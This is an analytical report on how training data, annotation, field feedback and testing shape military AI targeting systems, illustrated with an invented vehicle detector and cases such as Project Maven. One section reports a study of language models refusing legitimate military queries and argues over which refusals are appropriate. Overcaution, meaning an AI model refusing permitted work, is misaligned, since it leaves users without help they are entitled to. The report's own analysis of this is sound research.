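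Methods for collecting and sharing training data transfer to new settings better than the images themselves. Ukraine has shown how to collect footage from many units, label it and share it through a controlled platform, and another country could set up the same system before a war. CEPA describes the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment for training and testing models on real battlefield data, which opened in January 2026. CEPA also describes an older scheme that lets foreign developers try equipment in conditions close to combat and hear directly from front-line users.

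Borrowing data also has drawbacks. UNITED24 Media writes that partners can train models on the platform without direct access to classified information. This protects Ukrainian units but may leave partners unable to check for themselves which conditions the data covers. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes the data as a source of strategic leverage for Kyiv. An ally whose models need constant updating with this data would depend on Ukraine's continued goodwill.

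### Remedies before and after deployment

A developer can begin by listing the conditions that matter and collecting images for each combination of them. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, three sensors, six viewing angles and ten types of vehicle make 3,600 combinations, and camouflage, present or absent, doubles that. Nobody will collect real images for every combination, so somebody has to choose which to leave out. It makes sense to cover the likely ones first, and then those in which a mistake would kill civilians, even if they are rare. For example, the dataset may need more images of school buses on military roads than their frequency alone would justify.

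Data augmentation fills some gaps in the training data by altering images to add variety. Camus and colleagues randomly vary the image sharpness, background, sensor noise and vehicle position, and add small disturbances chosen to confuse the model. They later also assigned each training image one of nine kinds of ground at random. Single models then averaged 86.5% on the measured images, matching those trained on the best single ground, without anyone having to know in advance which ground that was. Because MSTAR covers only one field, they had to use simulated images to test other surfaces. Models trained on a single ground lost about 3.7 points on unfamiliar ground, while those trained on the mixture stayed between 92% and 95% on all nine.

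That is good evidence for varying a condition in the training data when its range is known but its exact value is not. The test surfaces came from the same nine statistical descriptions as the training surfaces, so the study does not show what happens on other kinds of ground. The simulated vehicles also had fixed turrets and no trees or bushes around them, which the researchers plan to change. Augmentation also cannot add examples of a countermeasure that no one has thought of.

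Maven's recovery in Ukraine is the clearest example of adapting a system with data from the actual theatre. According to Manson, in Bateman and Manson, the US team gathered more satellite images, many showing the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and pressed Microsoft and Amazon to retrain the algorithms overnight. The algorithms' scores then recovered. Kraus writes that by May 2022 US troops were regularly passing possible targets to Ukraine, 267 of them on the busiest day. The recovery took time even though the column was an unusually easy subject, with a great many identical vehicles in the open. Manson points out that an armed force that wants AI to speed up the first days of a war needs adapted algorithms on the first day.

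An armed force can collect training data early if it has guessed the opponent correctly. In 2023 the Maven team began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels. By 2025 the resulting models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, well enough to show to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but Manson says accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. She also reports that the attempt to put such recognition software on drones has not yet succeeded, partly because the software is hard to fit to many different aircraft and partly because suppliers deliver it late.

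An essay in Just Security, which accompanied a report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, takes the most sceptical view of these remedies. It argues that no system can be free of bias in every context, and that the best anyone can do is limit its use to situations where the bias is less likely to matter. Its examples, like the militia's white pickup trucks, are hard to fix with more images. Men digging beside a road at night may be planting a bomb, or they may be a road crew in a country where it is too hot to work by day. The Maven and radar results qualify this view, because coverage and retraining did recover much of the lost accuracy when the problem was what objects looked like. Where the same appearance means different things in different places, restricting the system's use is safer.

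### Coverage records, and who accepts them

Whichever remedy developers choose, people who later rely on the system need to know what data it was trained on. The Just Security essay asks how many examples of children with sticks, if any, were in the training data of a system meant to recognise guns. A soldier who does not know this cannot judge how far to trust the system's label. A data coverage record answers such questions in writing. For the invented detector, which was trained on 50,000 images, it might look like this.

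| Condition (invented) | Images | Separate flights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry farmland in summer | 31,000 | 240 | Archive of an earlier deployment |
| Test range, half the vehicles military | 12,000 | 35 | Own trials |
| Front-line roads, mixed weather | 6,000 | 410 | An ally's combat footage |
| Snow | 1,000 | 2 | Own trials |
| Vehicles under netting | 0 | 0 | None |

The column for flights matters because consecutive frames of video are nearly identical. The thousand images of snow, for example, were all taken on two mornings at one range. The record also shows that most of the data comes from a single season in a single country, which readers could not tell from the developer's figures of 90% and 5%.

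Janssens and Middeldorp propose that whoever puts a system on the market should register the research design before the results are known, including the choice of data, the errors it may contain and how the developers cleaned it, and should register later updates too. They support this with their second hypothetical case, in which a military buyer asks for a radar system with at least 85% accuracy and gets one. The buyer asks to see the research design only after the purchase, and the manufacturer refuses, citing trade secrets. All the training data came from clear, dry days. In a hailstorm the system triggers too early, the commander acts on it, and the base is lost. If the buyer had made disclosure a condition of the contract, it could have seen that the data lacked bad weather while it could still refuse the system.

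Registration would not have revealed that an employee in that story had also manipulated the data to reach the required figure, because a register contains only what the manufacturer chooses to declare. To detect this, the buyer would need access to the data itself, or its own test images that the manufacturer has never seen.

Janssens and Middeldorp place responsibility for these demands on the government that buys the system, or on the coalition in a NATO operation. They explicitly exclude the commander, who they argue cannot review in real time a volume of data that was already too large for people to handle. Their cases are hypothetical, but the reasoning applies to real purchases, because only the buyer can demand the record before it pays. Since a person has to read the coverage table, the duty must fall on a named official in the ministry, who accepts the coverage for listed conditions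 and states which ones are missing. For the invented detector, that official could accept the coverage for dry farmland in summer and refuse it for snow and netting.

The commander only has to check whether today's conditions are on the list, which a person in the field can do. The commander does not have to estimate how the model will perform. If it starts to snow and snow is not on the list, the approval no longer applies, and the brigade goes back to watching the video without the boxes until the official accepts new evidence.

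## Labels and human feedback in training

A coverage record counts the images for each condition, but it does not show whether their labels are right. Training software measures correctness only against those labels. If annotators, the people who label the images, mark a farmer's pickup as military, the software adjusts the model towards classifying such pickups as military and scores the change as an improvement.

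### What a label claims

Anyone who knows tanks can check the label "tank" against a clear enough picture, but "combatant" describes a person's legal position. Under the law of armed conflict, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A person's status can therefore change within minutes without any change in appearance, and the picture may not show the reason. Vehicles raise the same difficulty. A civilian lorry carrying shells to a battery may be a lawful target, while an army ambulance painted the same green as a troop carrier is normally protected.

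Developers get round this by using something visible or recorded as a stand-in for status. The Just Security essay gives the example of a system that identifies threats by whether people carry guns, which would be biased against farmers protecting their livestock. It also cites reports that frequent changes of phone number, combined with other indicators, could lead a system in Gaza to code a person as a combatant. Civilians there often change numbers because they have lost their phones or their service. A sensor may also not record the deciding detail. Infrared images contain no colour, so a red cross on a roof may not show.

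The invented detector's label, "military vehicle", mixes the two kinds of claim. Annotators could label "pickup with a mounted gun" fairly reliably and leave the analyst and the officer, who know the day's situation, to judge whether it may be attacked. Project Maven may be moving in the other direction. According to ExecutiveGov, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said that the project's next phase would detect potential threats as well as identify objects, with new models for equipment "or even behaviors". Annotators can see a behaviour, such as digging beside a road at night, but would have to guess its purpose.

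The right label can also change over time, as with the militia's white pickups, and an army's own orders can cause the change. Rules of engagement state when soldiers may use force, and commanders rewrite them as a campaign develops. If a militia in the detector's area signs a ceasefire, the label "target" becomes wrong for every old image of its gun trucks, while "pickup with a mounted gun" remains correct. Moving the detector to a country where the police drive such trucks would have the same effect.

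A label that depends on a rule needs a record of which version of the rule the annotator applied, because the rule may change. International guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016, and *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* reports that models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, describe a similar problem in online moderation, where the right decision on a message depends on guidelines that change often and on events not explained in the message.

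### From written instructions to a finished label

Labelling starts with written instructions that list the classes and explain how to treat hard cases. Annotators then draw boxes and choose classes, and often two or more of them label the same image. If they disagree, an adjudicator decides, ideally someone with more expertise.

The United States buys much of this labelling work from contractors. NGA, which runs the imagery side of Maven, gave Scale AI a one-year contract for Maven labels in July 2024, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements*. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) reports that Enabled Intelligence won a much larger contract, Sequoia, in September 2025, worth up to $708 million over seven years. The company specialises in labelling for classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs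 NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*. Successive contractors may interpret a class such as "military truck" differently, and a model trained on both sets of labels learns a mixture of the two interpretations.

Another objective, listed in NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, is to get better at converting its analysts' structured observations into labels. The analysts know the equipment, but they write their observations for purposes other than training a model. If an analyst records three missile launchers but not the trucks around them, training software may treat the trucks as background.

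Overall agreement between annotators can hide a serious disagreement about the rare class. In an invented case, two annotators each mark 100 of 1,000 vehicles as military, and 70 of their choices coincide. They agree on 940 vehicles, or 94%, mostly because so many vehicles are plainly civilian. Of the 130 vehicles that at least one of them called military, they agree on only 54%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by marking 100 vehicles each at random, which is 82% here:

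kappa = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67

Some of the disputes over the 60 vehicles will come from careless mistakes, which an adjudicator can correct. Others will involve vehicles that nobody could identify from the image. A "cannot tell" label for these vehicles means the adjudicator doesn't have to guess and the dataset doesn't record the guess as a fact.

Two annotators can agree on a label and both be wrong, for example if both assume that every white pickup belongs to a farmer. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes that biased labels cannot be detected from observational data alone and that investigating them almost always requires experts in the field.

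Even a low rate of labelling errors can distort a test when one class is much larger than the other. If annotators wrongly label 2% of the invented road's 900 civilian vehicles as military, the test set appears to contain 118 military vehicles instead of 100. The same detector still flags 90 of the real ones and, if its errors are unrelated to the annotators', about one of the 18 mislabelled ones, so its measured detection rate falls from 90% to 77%.

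### Specifying and tracing annotation rules

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) lists 18 types of labelling error in data for self-driving cars, including wrong classes, badly drawn boxes and missing attributes. The list comes from interviews with 20 experts in a study of six companies and four research institutes in Europe and the UK. Interviews cannot show how often each error occurs, but the causes the experts described, such as vague guidelines, missing domain knowledge and poor hand-offs between firms, could easily arise in a military supply chain too.

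*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) proposes two documents to prevent such errors. In the first, the developer and the labelling firm agree on the purpose of the data, the conditions it must cover, the classes, the quality checks and who may change the rules. The second breaks the instructions into individual rules that a reviewer can test. The paper's example is an automatic braking system. Annotators must ignore a pedestrian's reflection in a shop window, because otherwise the car learns to brake for pedestrians who aren't there. They must label a person in a wheelchair as a rider but add an extra label, because wheelchairs move more slowly than bicycles.

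A rule for the invented detector could take the same form.

| Field | Invented rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A pickup carries people with visible long guns |
| Setting | Daylight drone video, rules of engagement version 3 |
| Action | Label it "pickup, armed people visible", not "military" |
| Reason | Farmers and village guards in the area also carry guns |
| Acceptance test | A weekly audit of 10% of images finds no vehicle labelled military because of a gun alone |
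| Traces to | Agreed purpose: the detector describes vehicles, and people decide their status |

In the braking example, each batch of labels also carries the version number of the rules, and a major revision means retraining every annotator. An army that did the same could find and correct the labels affected by a ceasefire without relabelling the whole dataset. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends keeping a similar record of who decided what labels to include, what they were called and how they were generated.

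Peng and colleagues report that their first document addresses 29 of 44 root causes of annotation error and their second addresses 18. They counted by matching the documents' features to the causes, and have not yet tested the method in industry. They acknowledge that it does not prevent fatigue, which matters when annotators label thousands of frames of road.

### Feedback from the field

Armed forces want models that keep learning after deployment. The US Navy has signed a $99.7 million deal with Domino Data Lab for software to help undersea drones learn to recognise unfamiliar mines in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Tom's Hardware. The software should let operators spot a model's failures and push corrections in days instead of months. But operators can only correct failures that somebody notices, and people notice some kinds of failure much more easily than others.

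Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, after the 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*, which illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, so the known outcomes come from a group that judges selected.

In the case of the invented detector, the selection starts with the detector itself. Assume for now that the analyst judges every box correctly.

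| Invented road, 1,000 vehicles | Military | Civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, then checked by the analyst | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged, checked by nobody | 10 | 855 | 865 |

An engineer can calculate the correct precision, 67%, from the feedback, but not the miss rate, because the 10 missed vehicles are among the 865 that nobody checked. Every military vehicle in the feedback is one that the detector found, so an engineer who used only these records would calculate that it finds 100%. The records would be the same whether none or all of the 865 unchecked vehicles were military, so they are consistent with a detection rate anywhere from 9% to 100%. If the engineer labels all 865 as civilian and retrains the model on them, it learns to keep missing the 10.

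In medical research, partial verification bias can arise when doctors carry out the definitive examination mainly on patients who tested positive. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that leaving out the patients who weren't examined makes the test look better at finding disease than it is.

Statistical correction works only under conditions that the detector does not meet. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether somebody observed the outcome is unrelated to what it was. It also assumes strict overlap, which means that every kind of case has some real chance of being observed. An unflagged vehicle has no chance of being checked, so overlap fails, and reweighting the 135 boxes cannot fix that. In *Learning under selective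 labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. They suggest filling in some missing labels where experts decide consistently. That could help with city buses, but it would be risky for white pickups because analysts may be consistently wrong about them.

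A more dependable remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged vehicles, which gives each of them a chance of being observed. The sample has to be large, because a reviewer who checks 100 of the 865 has a 29% chance of finding none of the 10 misses. Finding none would still leave up to about 24 misses plausible at the usual 95% level, and with 24 misses the detector would be finding only 79% of military vehicles. A sample of 300 would include three or four misses on average and would have only about a 1% chance of including none.

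*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the same advice for medicine and points out that researchers may struggle to set the sample size in advance. In one of its examples, only 97 of 6,745 people with negative tests had the definitive examination. Army analysts must spend time watching some of the empty road that the detector was meant to spare them. Pooling the samples from several weeks would reduce their daily work, provided conditions stay much the same.

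### Why an accepted box is a weak label

The calculation assumed a perfect analyst, but people often go along with a machine's output, a tendency known as automation bias. An analyst's click on "accept" is then a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for the fact of interest. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses such proxies in criminal justice, including re-arrest as a measure of reoffending. If the hypothetical analyst rejects only 30 of the 45 wrong boxes, the feedback contains 105 "military" vehicles, of which 15 are civilian, and the detector's precision appears to be 78% instead of 67%. If the analyst accepts everything, precision appears to be 100%. An engineer who retrained the detector on these clicks would be using its accepted mistakes as correct examples.

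Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, simulated this loop with about 31,000 intensive-care records. Their model predicted which patients would die within 48 hours, and they retrained it every year. They assumed every false alarm became a recorded death, as if doctors had given only palliative care to a patient who would otherwise have lived. Over two decades of simulated updates, the models became worse at identifying the patients really at risk, and complex models with many false alarms declined fastest. Scores calculated from the corrupted records can look stable or improve while this happens.

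The simulation was deliberately a worst case, because nobody in it corrected the model. The damage was smaller when the researchers assumed that some of the false alarms did not enter the records. They also tried software that searches for corrupted labels, but on one dataset none of the methods did better than chance. Frequent updates did little extra harm when the researchers kept the original training data, but much more when each update discarded older records. An army that retrains every few weeks against a changing enemy will have good reasons to discard old images, so it needs another way to keep its new labels accurate.

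Adam and colleagues recommend recording the clinician's opinion in a random fraction of cases, both before the prediction appears and immediately afterwards. The difference measures how much the model influenced the person, and engineers can leave unreliable cases out of the next update. For the detector, a second analyst could label a random sample of video without seeing the boxes or the first analyst's decisions. If the first analyst had accepted all 135 boxes, an accurate blind review of 45 of them would find about 15 wrong. The sample should also include unflagged vehicles, since reviewing only the boxes would again miss the 865. Both analysts may still mistake a good decoy for a tank, so some checks need a better source than the video, such as a closer flight or a report from the ground.

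### Preference training and military language models

Language models learn from a different kind of label. After a model has learned to continue text, developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. In a common version of this preference training, a second model learns to give each answer a score *r* such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

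Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high scores. Each label reflects the annotator's judgement about who is asking and why. If a stranger asks how insurgents hide roadside bombs, an annotator working for a consumer product may reasonably prefer a refusal, but a soldier who clears roads needs the answer.

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, measured how far these civilian assumptions carry over to military use. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic and common queries that a model might consider unsafe, and the researchers tested 31 public models and three military ones on them. Among the public models, the share of queries answered ranged from 66.7% for DeepSeek R1 to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. The veterans chose queries that were likely to provoke refusals, so these figures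 do not measure how often models would refuse soldiers' queries in ordinary work. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and has an interest in showing that civilian ones are inadequate.

*EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes further training of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. EdgeRunner reports that the adapted model matched or beat GPT-5 on most settings of the company's four military tests, which cover combat arms, combat medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. But the adapted model refused 96.7% of the veterans' queries, against 97.0% for the original, a difference of less than one query. The additional military knowledge had almost no effect on what the model would agree to answer. Another EdgeRunner model, built on one from Mistral, refused only 33.8%, but without a result for the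 Mistral original it is impossible to tell how much of that came from the military training.

Who writes the test questions also affects the result. gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0% of the veterans' queries but only 78.5% of the 1,500 variations that three language models produced from them. The variations ranked the tested models in much the same order, so they could be used to compare models, but they understated how often the models refuse. A separate set, which a model wrote from a list of topics, contained made-up terms and unanswerable questions, such as one about the defences of an unnamed aircraft carrier.

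FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that closed military models should reach zero refusals. Their test cannot support a goal that broad, because it treats every query as legitimate and counts every refusal as a failure. It contains no request that a military model ought to refuse, such as one for help in planning an attack on a working hospital. To train a model to tell legitimate requests from those it should refuse, an armed force would need preference labels for both kinds from people who know both military work and the law.

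Collecting ratings from soldiers during ordinary work would be cheaper, but these ratings have the same weakness as accepted boxes. For example, an officer who picks the clearer of two draft spot reports may not have checked the number of vehicles in either.

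## Testing a system for conditions that cannot be fully foreseen

Engineers can count a system's errors in a test if the test data is correctly labelled, but the result only supports claims about conditions like those tested. An armed force needs a separate reason to think that the differences don't matter before it applies the result to other conditions.

### What a test without errors shows

Suppose the army that bought the invented detector wants to know how often it would nominate a marked ambulance. Testers fly a drone past marked ambulances 300 times, and the detector nominates none of them. It may still nominate one in later use, because an error that occurs once in a thousand passes would probably not appear in 300.

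The result does set a limit, however. Write *p* for the chance of a nomination on each pass, and assume that the passes are independent, so that one result tells the testers nothing about the next. The chance of *n* passes without a nomination is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

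(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the nomination rate after 300 passes with no nominations. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such test series would have produced at least one nomination.

A bound of 1% may still be too weak, because it allows for about 100 nominations if drones pass ambulances 10,000 times during a campaign. The testers would need 3,000 clean passes to lower the bound to 0.1%. A single nomination in the 300 passes would have raised it to about 1.6%.

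The bound also depends on where the passes took place.

| Condition (invented) | Passes | Ambulances nominated | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry farmland | 240 | 0 | 1.2% |
| Snow | 60 | 0 | 5% |
| City streets | 0 | – | None |
| All passes together | 300 | 0 | 1% |

The 1% figure applies when one pass in five is over snow. A brigade that spends January in snow should use the 5% figure from the snow passes, which is a poor result for an ambulance. The detector wrongly flags 5% of civilian vehicles in general. At that rate, 300 passes would have produced about 15 nominations, so the full test shows that it treats ambulances differently from ordinary vans. Snow on the roof may hide the red cross, and the 60 passes over snow are only weak evidence that the detector still makes this distinction there. A detector with a 5% error rate would get through them without a nomination about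 one time in twenty.

The test gives no bound for city streets. The other 300 passes could substitute for passes over streets only if the detector performed the same there, and there is good reason to doubt that, because ambulances on streets can be in shade between parked vans.

Test trials can easily fail to be independent. If the 300 passes were near-identical video frames from three flights, the evidence would be closer to three trials than to 300, and three trials without an error leave an upper bound of 63%. Engineers can run a retrained detector on the recorded video, but if they keep adjusting the detector until it makes no errors on that video, they are fitting it to the test.

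### Split tests, stress tests, simulation and exercises

The table is an example of a split test, in which testers report each condition separately. Splitting exposes weaknesses that an average hides, but it requires many more passes. Getting a 1% bound for each of the 3,600 combinations of terrain, weather, sensor, angle and vehicle counted earlier would take over a million passes. Testers therefore merge conditions, treating them as alike. Reporting many bounds also makes it more likely that at least one is wrong. With five conditions and a 95% bound for each, the chance that at least one true rate lies above its bound can be as high as 23%.

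A split test also misses any condition the testers did not list. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the illustrative example of a targeting model that was trained on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Testers would easily find this error if they had listed deserts. They would be less likely to list a destroyed tank without its turret, which was one of the things Maven's algorithms failed to recognise in Ukraine.

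In a stress test, testers choose the conditions they expect to be hardest. They might cover half of an ambulance's red cross with snow, film through a dirty lens, or add blur in steps until the detector starts to nominate ambulances as targets. Increasing one difficulty in steps is especially useful because it can produce a limit that a commander can apply, such as a minimum visibility of 800 metres. Such limits help define the operating envelope, the stated range of conditions for which there is evidence that a system works.

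The rule of three does not apply to cases that testers picked by hand, since they are not a random sample of what the detector will encounter. Ten errors in 40 hard cases do not imply an error rate of 25% in service, and no errors in 40 may only mean that the testers didn't think of the cases that would make the detector fail. It helps to employ testers who benefit from finding faults, because the enemy also benefits from finding them.

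A computer could simulate 30,000 passes overnight. If none produced a nomination, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.01% on the error rate, but only for the simulator. In the radar experiments described earlier, changing only the simulated ground shifted accuracy on real images by more than eight points. Simulated passes are therefore better for finding possible failures, which testers can then try to reproduce with a real drone, than for proving that failures are rare.

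Live exercises use real equipment, crews and radios, so they can reveal problems between systems that work well separately. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) describes an exercise at Fort Bragg in which the US Army used autonomous trucks, drone swarms, mine detectors and counter-drone tools together to breach a defended obstacle. Exercises are too expensive to repeat often, so they provide few trials from which to estimate error rates. If a crew breaches an obstacle six times without a serious error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is still 39%. Exercises also differ from combat because fellow soldiers play the enemy and follow safety rules, and there are no frightened civilians on the range.

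### Testing the person and the machine together

These methods measure how well the system and the person who will check its output work together only if that person takes part in the test. Testers might hope to estimate this by measuring the detector and the analyst separately and multiplying the results. In the invented example, the detector wrongly flags 5% of civilian vehicles in clear weather. If the analyst rejects two thirds of these flags, about 1.7% of civilian vehicles remain wrongly flagged.

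Suppose that snow doubles the detector's false alarms to 10% and also makes the video harder for the analyst to read, so that the analyst rejects only one third of them. The share that gets past both rises to 6.7%, four times as high as in clear weather. Testers who had measured the detector in snow but the analyst only in clear weather would have predicted 3.3%. Their prediction would be too low because snow weakens the analyst's check at the same time as it increases the detector's false alarms.

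Punzi and colleagues describe human oversight as a rule that takes the input, the machine's answer and the person's expertise, and returns "accept" or "reject". A test of the human-machine team has to reproduce all three as they will be in service. If an analyst sees sharp video in the test but compressed video in the field, the test covers a different task. The same is true if a captain with ten years' experience stands in for a new private.

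Military Times reports that in a recent Army Research Laboratory study, 13 soldiers spent two weeks in a simulation, operating a formation that included a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and small drones. People controlled the opposing force, so it could adapt, unlike a set of recorded images. The soldiers adapted quickly and developed effective ways of coordinating, and they rated their workload as stable even as missions became more complex.

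That is evidence that soldiers can operate such a formation under the simulated conditions. It does not show how an entire brigade would cope, and workload ratings can stay stable even when checking is poor, because an analyst who accepts every box has little work to do. Experiments on reviewers measure their errors directly. A team test can do the same only if it includes nominations that the testers, but not the team, know are wrong. These should be about as rare as they would be in service, since people who meet an error every minute are likely to stay more alert than people who meet one a week.

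### Checks while the system is running

No test before fielding will cover every condition, so engineers add checks that run during use. The simplest relies on the model's confidence score. Scores are calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the boxes scored at 90% contain a military vehicle. Engineers measure this on labelled images and correct the scores where necessary. The correction holds only for similar images and, as in the earlier examples, a different share of military vehicles or a new sensor can make the scores unreliable again.

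A different check measures how unfamiliar an image is. Software summarises the shapes and textures of each training image as a list of numbers. It does the same for a new image, then calculates how far that list is from the closest ones in the training set. If the distance exceeds a limit, the system marks the image as unfamiliar. Engineers might set the limit so that 1% of ordinary images exceed it, which would cause about ten false warnings per 1,000 vehicles on a normal day.

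This works best for changes that alter the image, such as a first snowfall. It cannot detect a change in what a familiar image means, so the militia's white pickups would not trigger a warning. A good decoy may not trigger one either, because it is designed to resemble the training images.

Somebody then has to decide when a doubtful case should go to a person. Let *L* be the cost of a wrong answer and *R* the cost of a referral, including the person's time, the delay and the mistakes that the person will still make. If the machine's answer has a chance *e* of being wrong, letting it stand costs *eL* on average. Referral is the cheaper choice when

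*eL* > *R*, or *e* > *R*/*L*

This is known as Chow's rule. In the invented case, the analyst already sees every box, but the rule could determine which unmarked vehicles the analyst should also see. If missing a military vehicle is as bad as making 20 referrals, the analyst should see every unmarked vehicle with more than a 5% chance of being military.

The rule is optimal if *e* and *R* are right, and in war neither is likely to stay right for long. The model supplies *e*. If it gives a tank under netting a 2% chance of being military, the analyst never sees that tank, even if a fifth of the objects that look like it are tanks. *R* changes with the number of referrals. When 400 cases arrive in an hour instead of 40, the analyst has a tenth of the time for each and makes more mistakes. A drone that has lost its radio link can't refer cases to anyone, so somebody must decide before take-off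 whether it should break off or continue if that happens.

Conformal prediction seems to offer a firmer guarantee, because its mathematics holds however good or bad the model is. The method returns a set of labels instead of one. Engineers take, say, 99 labelled vehicles that the model has not trained on. For each vehicle, they calculate an error score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. They then find the 90th smallest score. If it is 0.7, the software returns, for each new vehicle, every label with a model probability of at least 30%. A vehicle that gets both labels, "military" and "civilian", is a natural case for referral.

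The guarantee depends on the new vehicle coming from the same source as the 99. If it does, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are ranked from lowest to highest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the returned set contains the correct label.

Distribution shift breaks the first step of this argument. If the 99 vehicles came from summer footage and the new one stands in snow, its score is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If the model gives the correct label a score of at least 30% in only six out of ten cases in snow, the set contains the correct label 60% of the time, although the documented rate is still 90%. Engineers can correct this with 99 newly labelled vehicles in snow, but only after it has snowed and someone has checked the labels.

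Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over all vehicles. If one vehicle in ten is military, the method could include the correct label for 94% of civilian vehicles and only 54% of military ones and still meet the 90% guarantee. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating each class separately. They can do the same for each type of weather they know about, but not for conditions missing from their list.

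### Choosing which number to report

A seller can mislead buyers with honest test results by choosing which ones to report. On the invented road with 1,000 vehicles, the detector classifies 945 correctly. The seller could truthfully advertise 94.5% accuracy or a 90% detection rate, even though a third of the boxes the detector draws are wrong. A program that never drew a box would be 90% accurate on the same road.

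Selection among repeated tests is harder to notice. Janssens and Middeldorp call the manipulation of performance figures probability hacking, including unintended cases such as the start-up in their example, whose data contained only fixed-wing drones. Their other hypothetical buyer demanded 85% accuracy from a counter-drone radar, and they argue that such thresholds give manufacturers an incentive to manipulate the figure. A system that is right 80% of the time has about a 13% chance of scoring 85% or more in a test of 100 cases. If the manufacturer runs 20 such tests and reports only the best, it has about a 94% chance of meeting the requirement without altering any data.

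The two researchers propose that the manufacturer register the research design beforehand, which would require it to declare the number of tests and the measure of success before seeing any results. They consider probability hacking very difficult or even impossible to discover afterwards. That seems too pessimistic about the reported accuracy, which a buyer could check with one new test on 1,000 images that the manufacturer has never seen. A system with a true accuracy of 80% would almost never reach 85% on that test. The buyer might never learn how the manufacturer arrived at the original figure, but would know not to rely on it.

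Janssens and Middeldorp also warn against requiring developers to prove, without context, that a model can distinguish civilian from military objects. They argue that this gives a false sense of complying with the law of armed conflict, because the distinction depends on the situation. The ambulance test supports their argument, since its 1% means little without a place and season. But they go too far when they write that a commander must be able to trust a system's outcomes "blindly". In their own story, a hailstorm disables a radar that its maker had trained on dry days, and even a correct accuracy figure for dry days would not have made blind trust safe in hail.

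### Speed and the Pentagon's test office

Thorough testing takes time, and the Pentagon's leaders treat delay as a danger in itself. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, listed test and evaluation among the barriers that the department now regards as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development*. In a memo to commanders, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The argument has merit. A counter-drone system that arrives six months late protects nobody during those months, and a model tested briefly against current camouflage may perform better than one tested thoroughly against last year's.

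Hegseth had already cut back the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees realistic testing. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in combat. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo of 27 May 2025, reduced it to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week. The memo justified the cuts by stating that an internal review had found redundant functions that no law required, that these slowed weapons delivery, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

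GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they now had to cover more programmes, unfamiliar fields, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contractor's work stopped. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 within a year, although GAO attributes that to several factors.

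Accounts of the size of the cut differ. A letter from members of Congress to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) cites GAO for a drop in authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. The posts in GAO's appendix add up to 89 before the memo, 30 just after it and 45 by January 2026. By that count, the test office had regained 15 posts, which the letter does not mention, but still had only about half as many as before the memo.

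GAO's findings concern capacity and risk, and include no case of a weapon failing in combat because nobody had overseen its tests. The staff who warned of the danger also had an interest in keeping their office large. Their point about expertise is still credible. Someone who knows the sensor, the enemy and the place has to judge whether results from 300 passes over farmland apply to a city. A smaller office may be able to check that a test report is complete, but an officer from another field cannot easily see which condition the tests left out.

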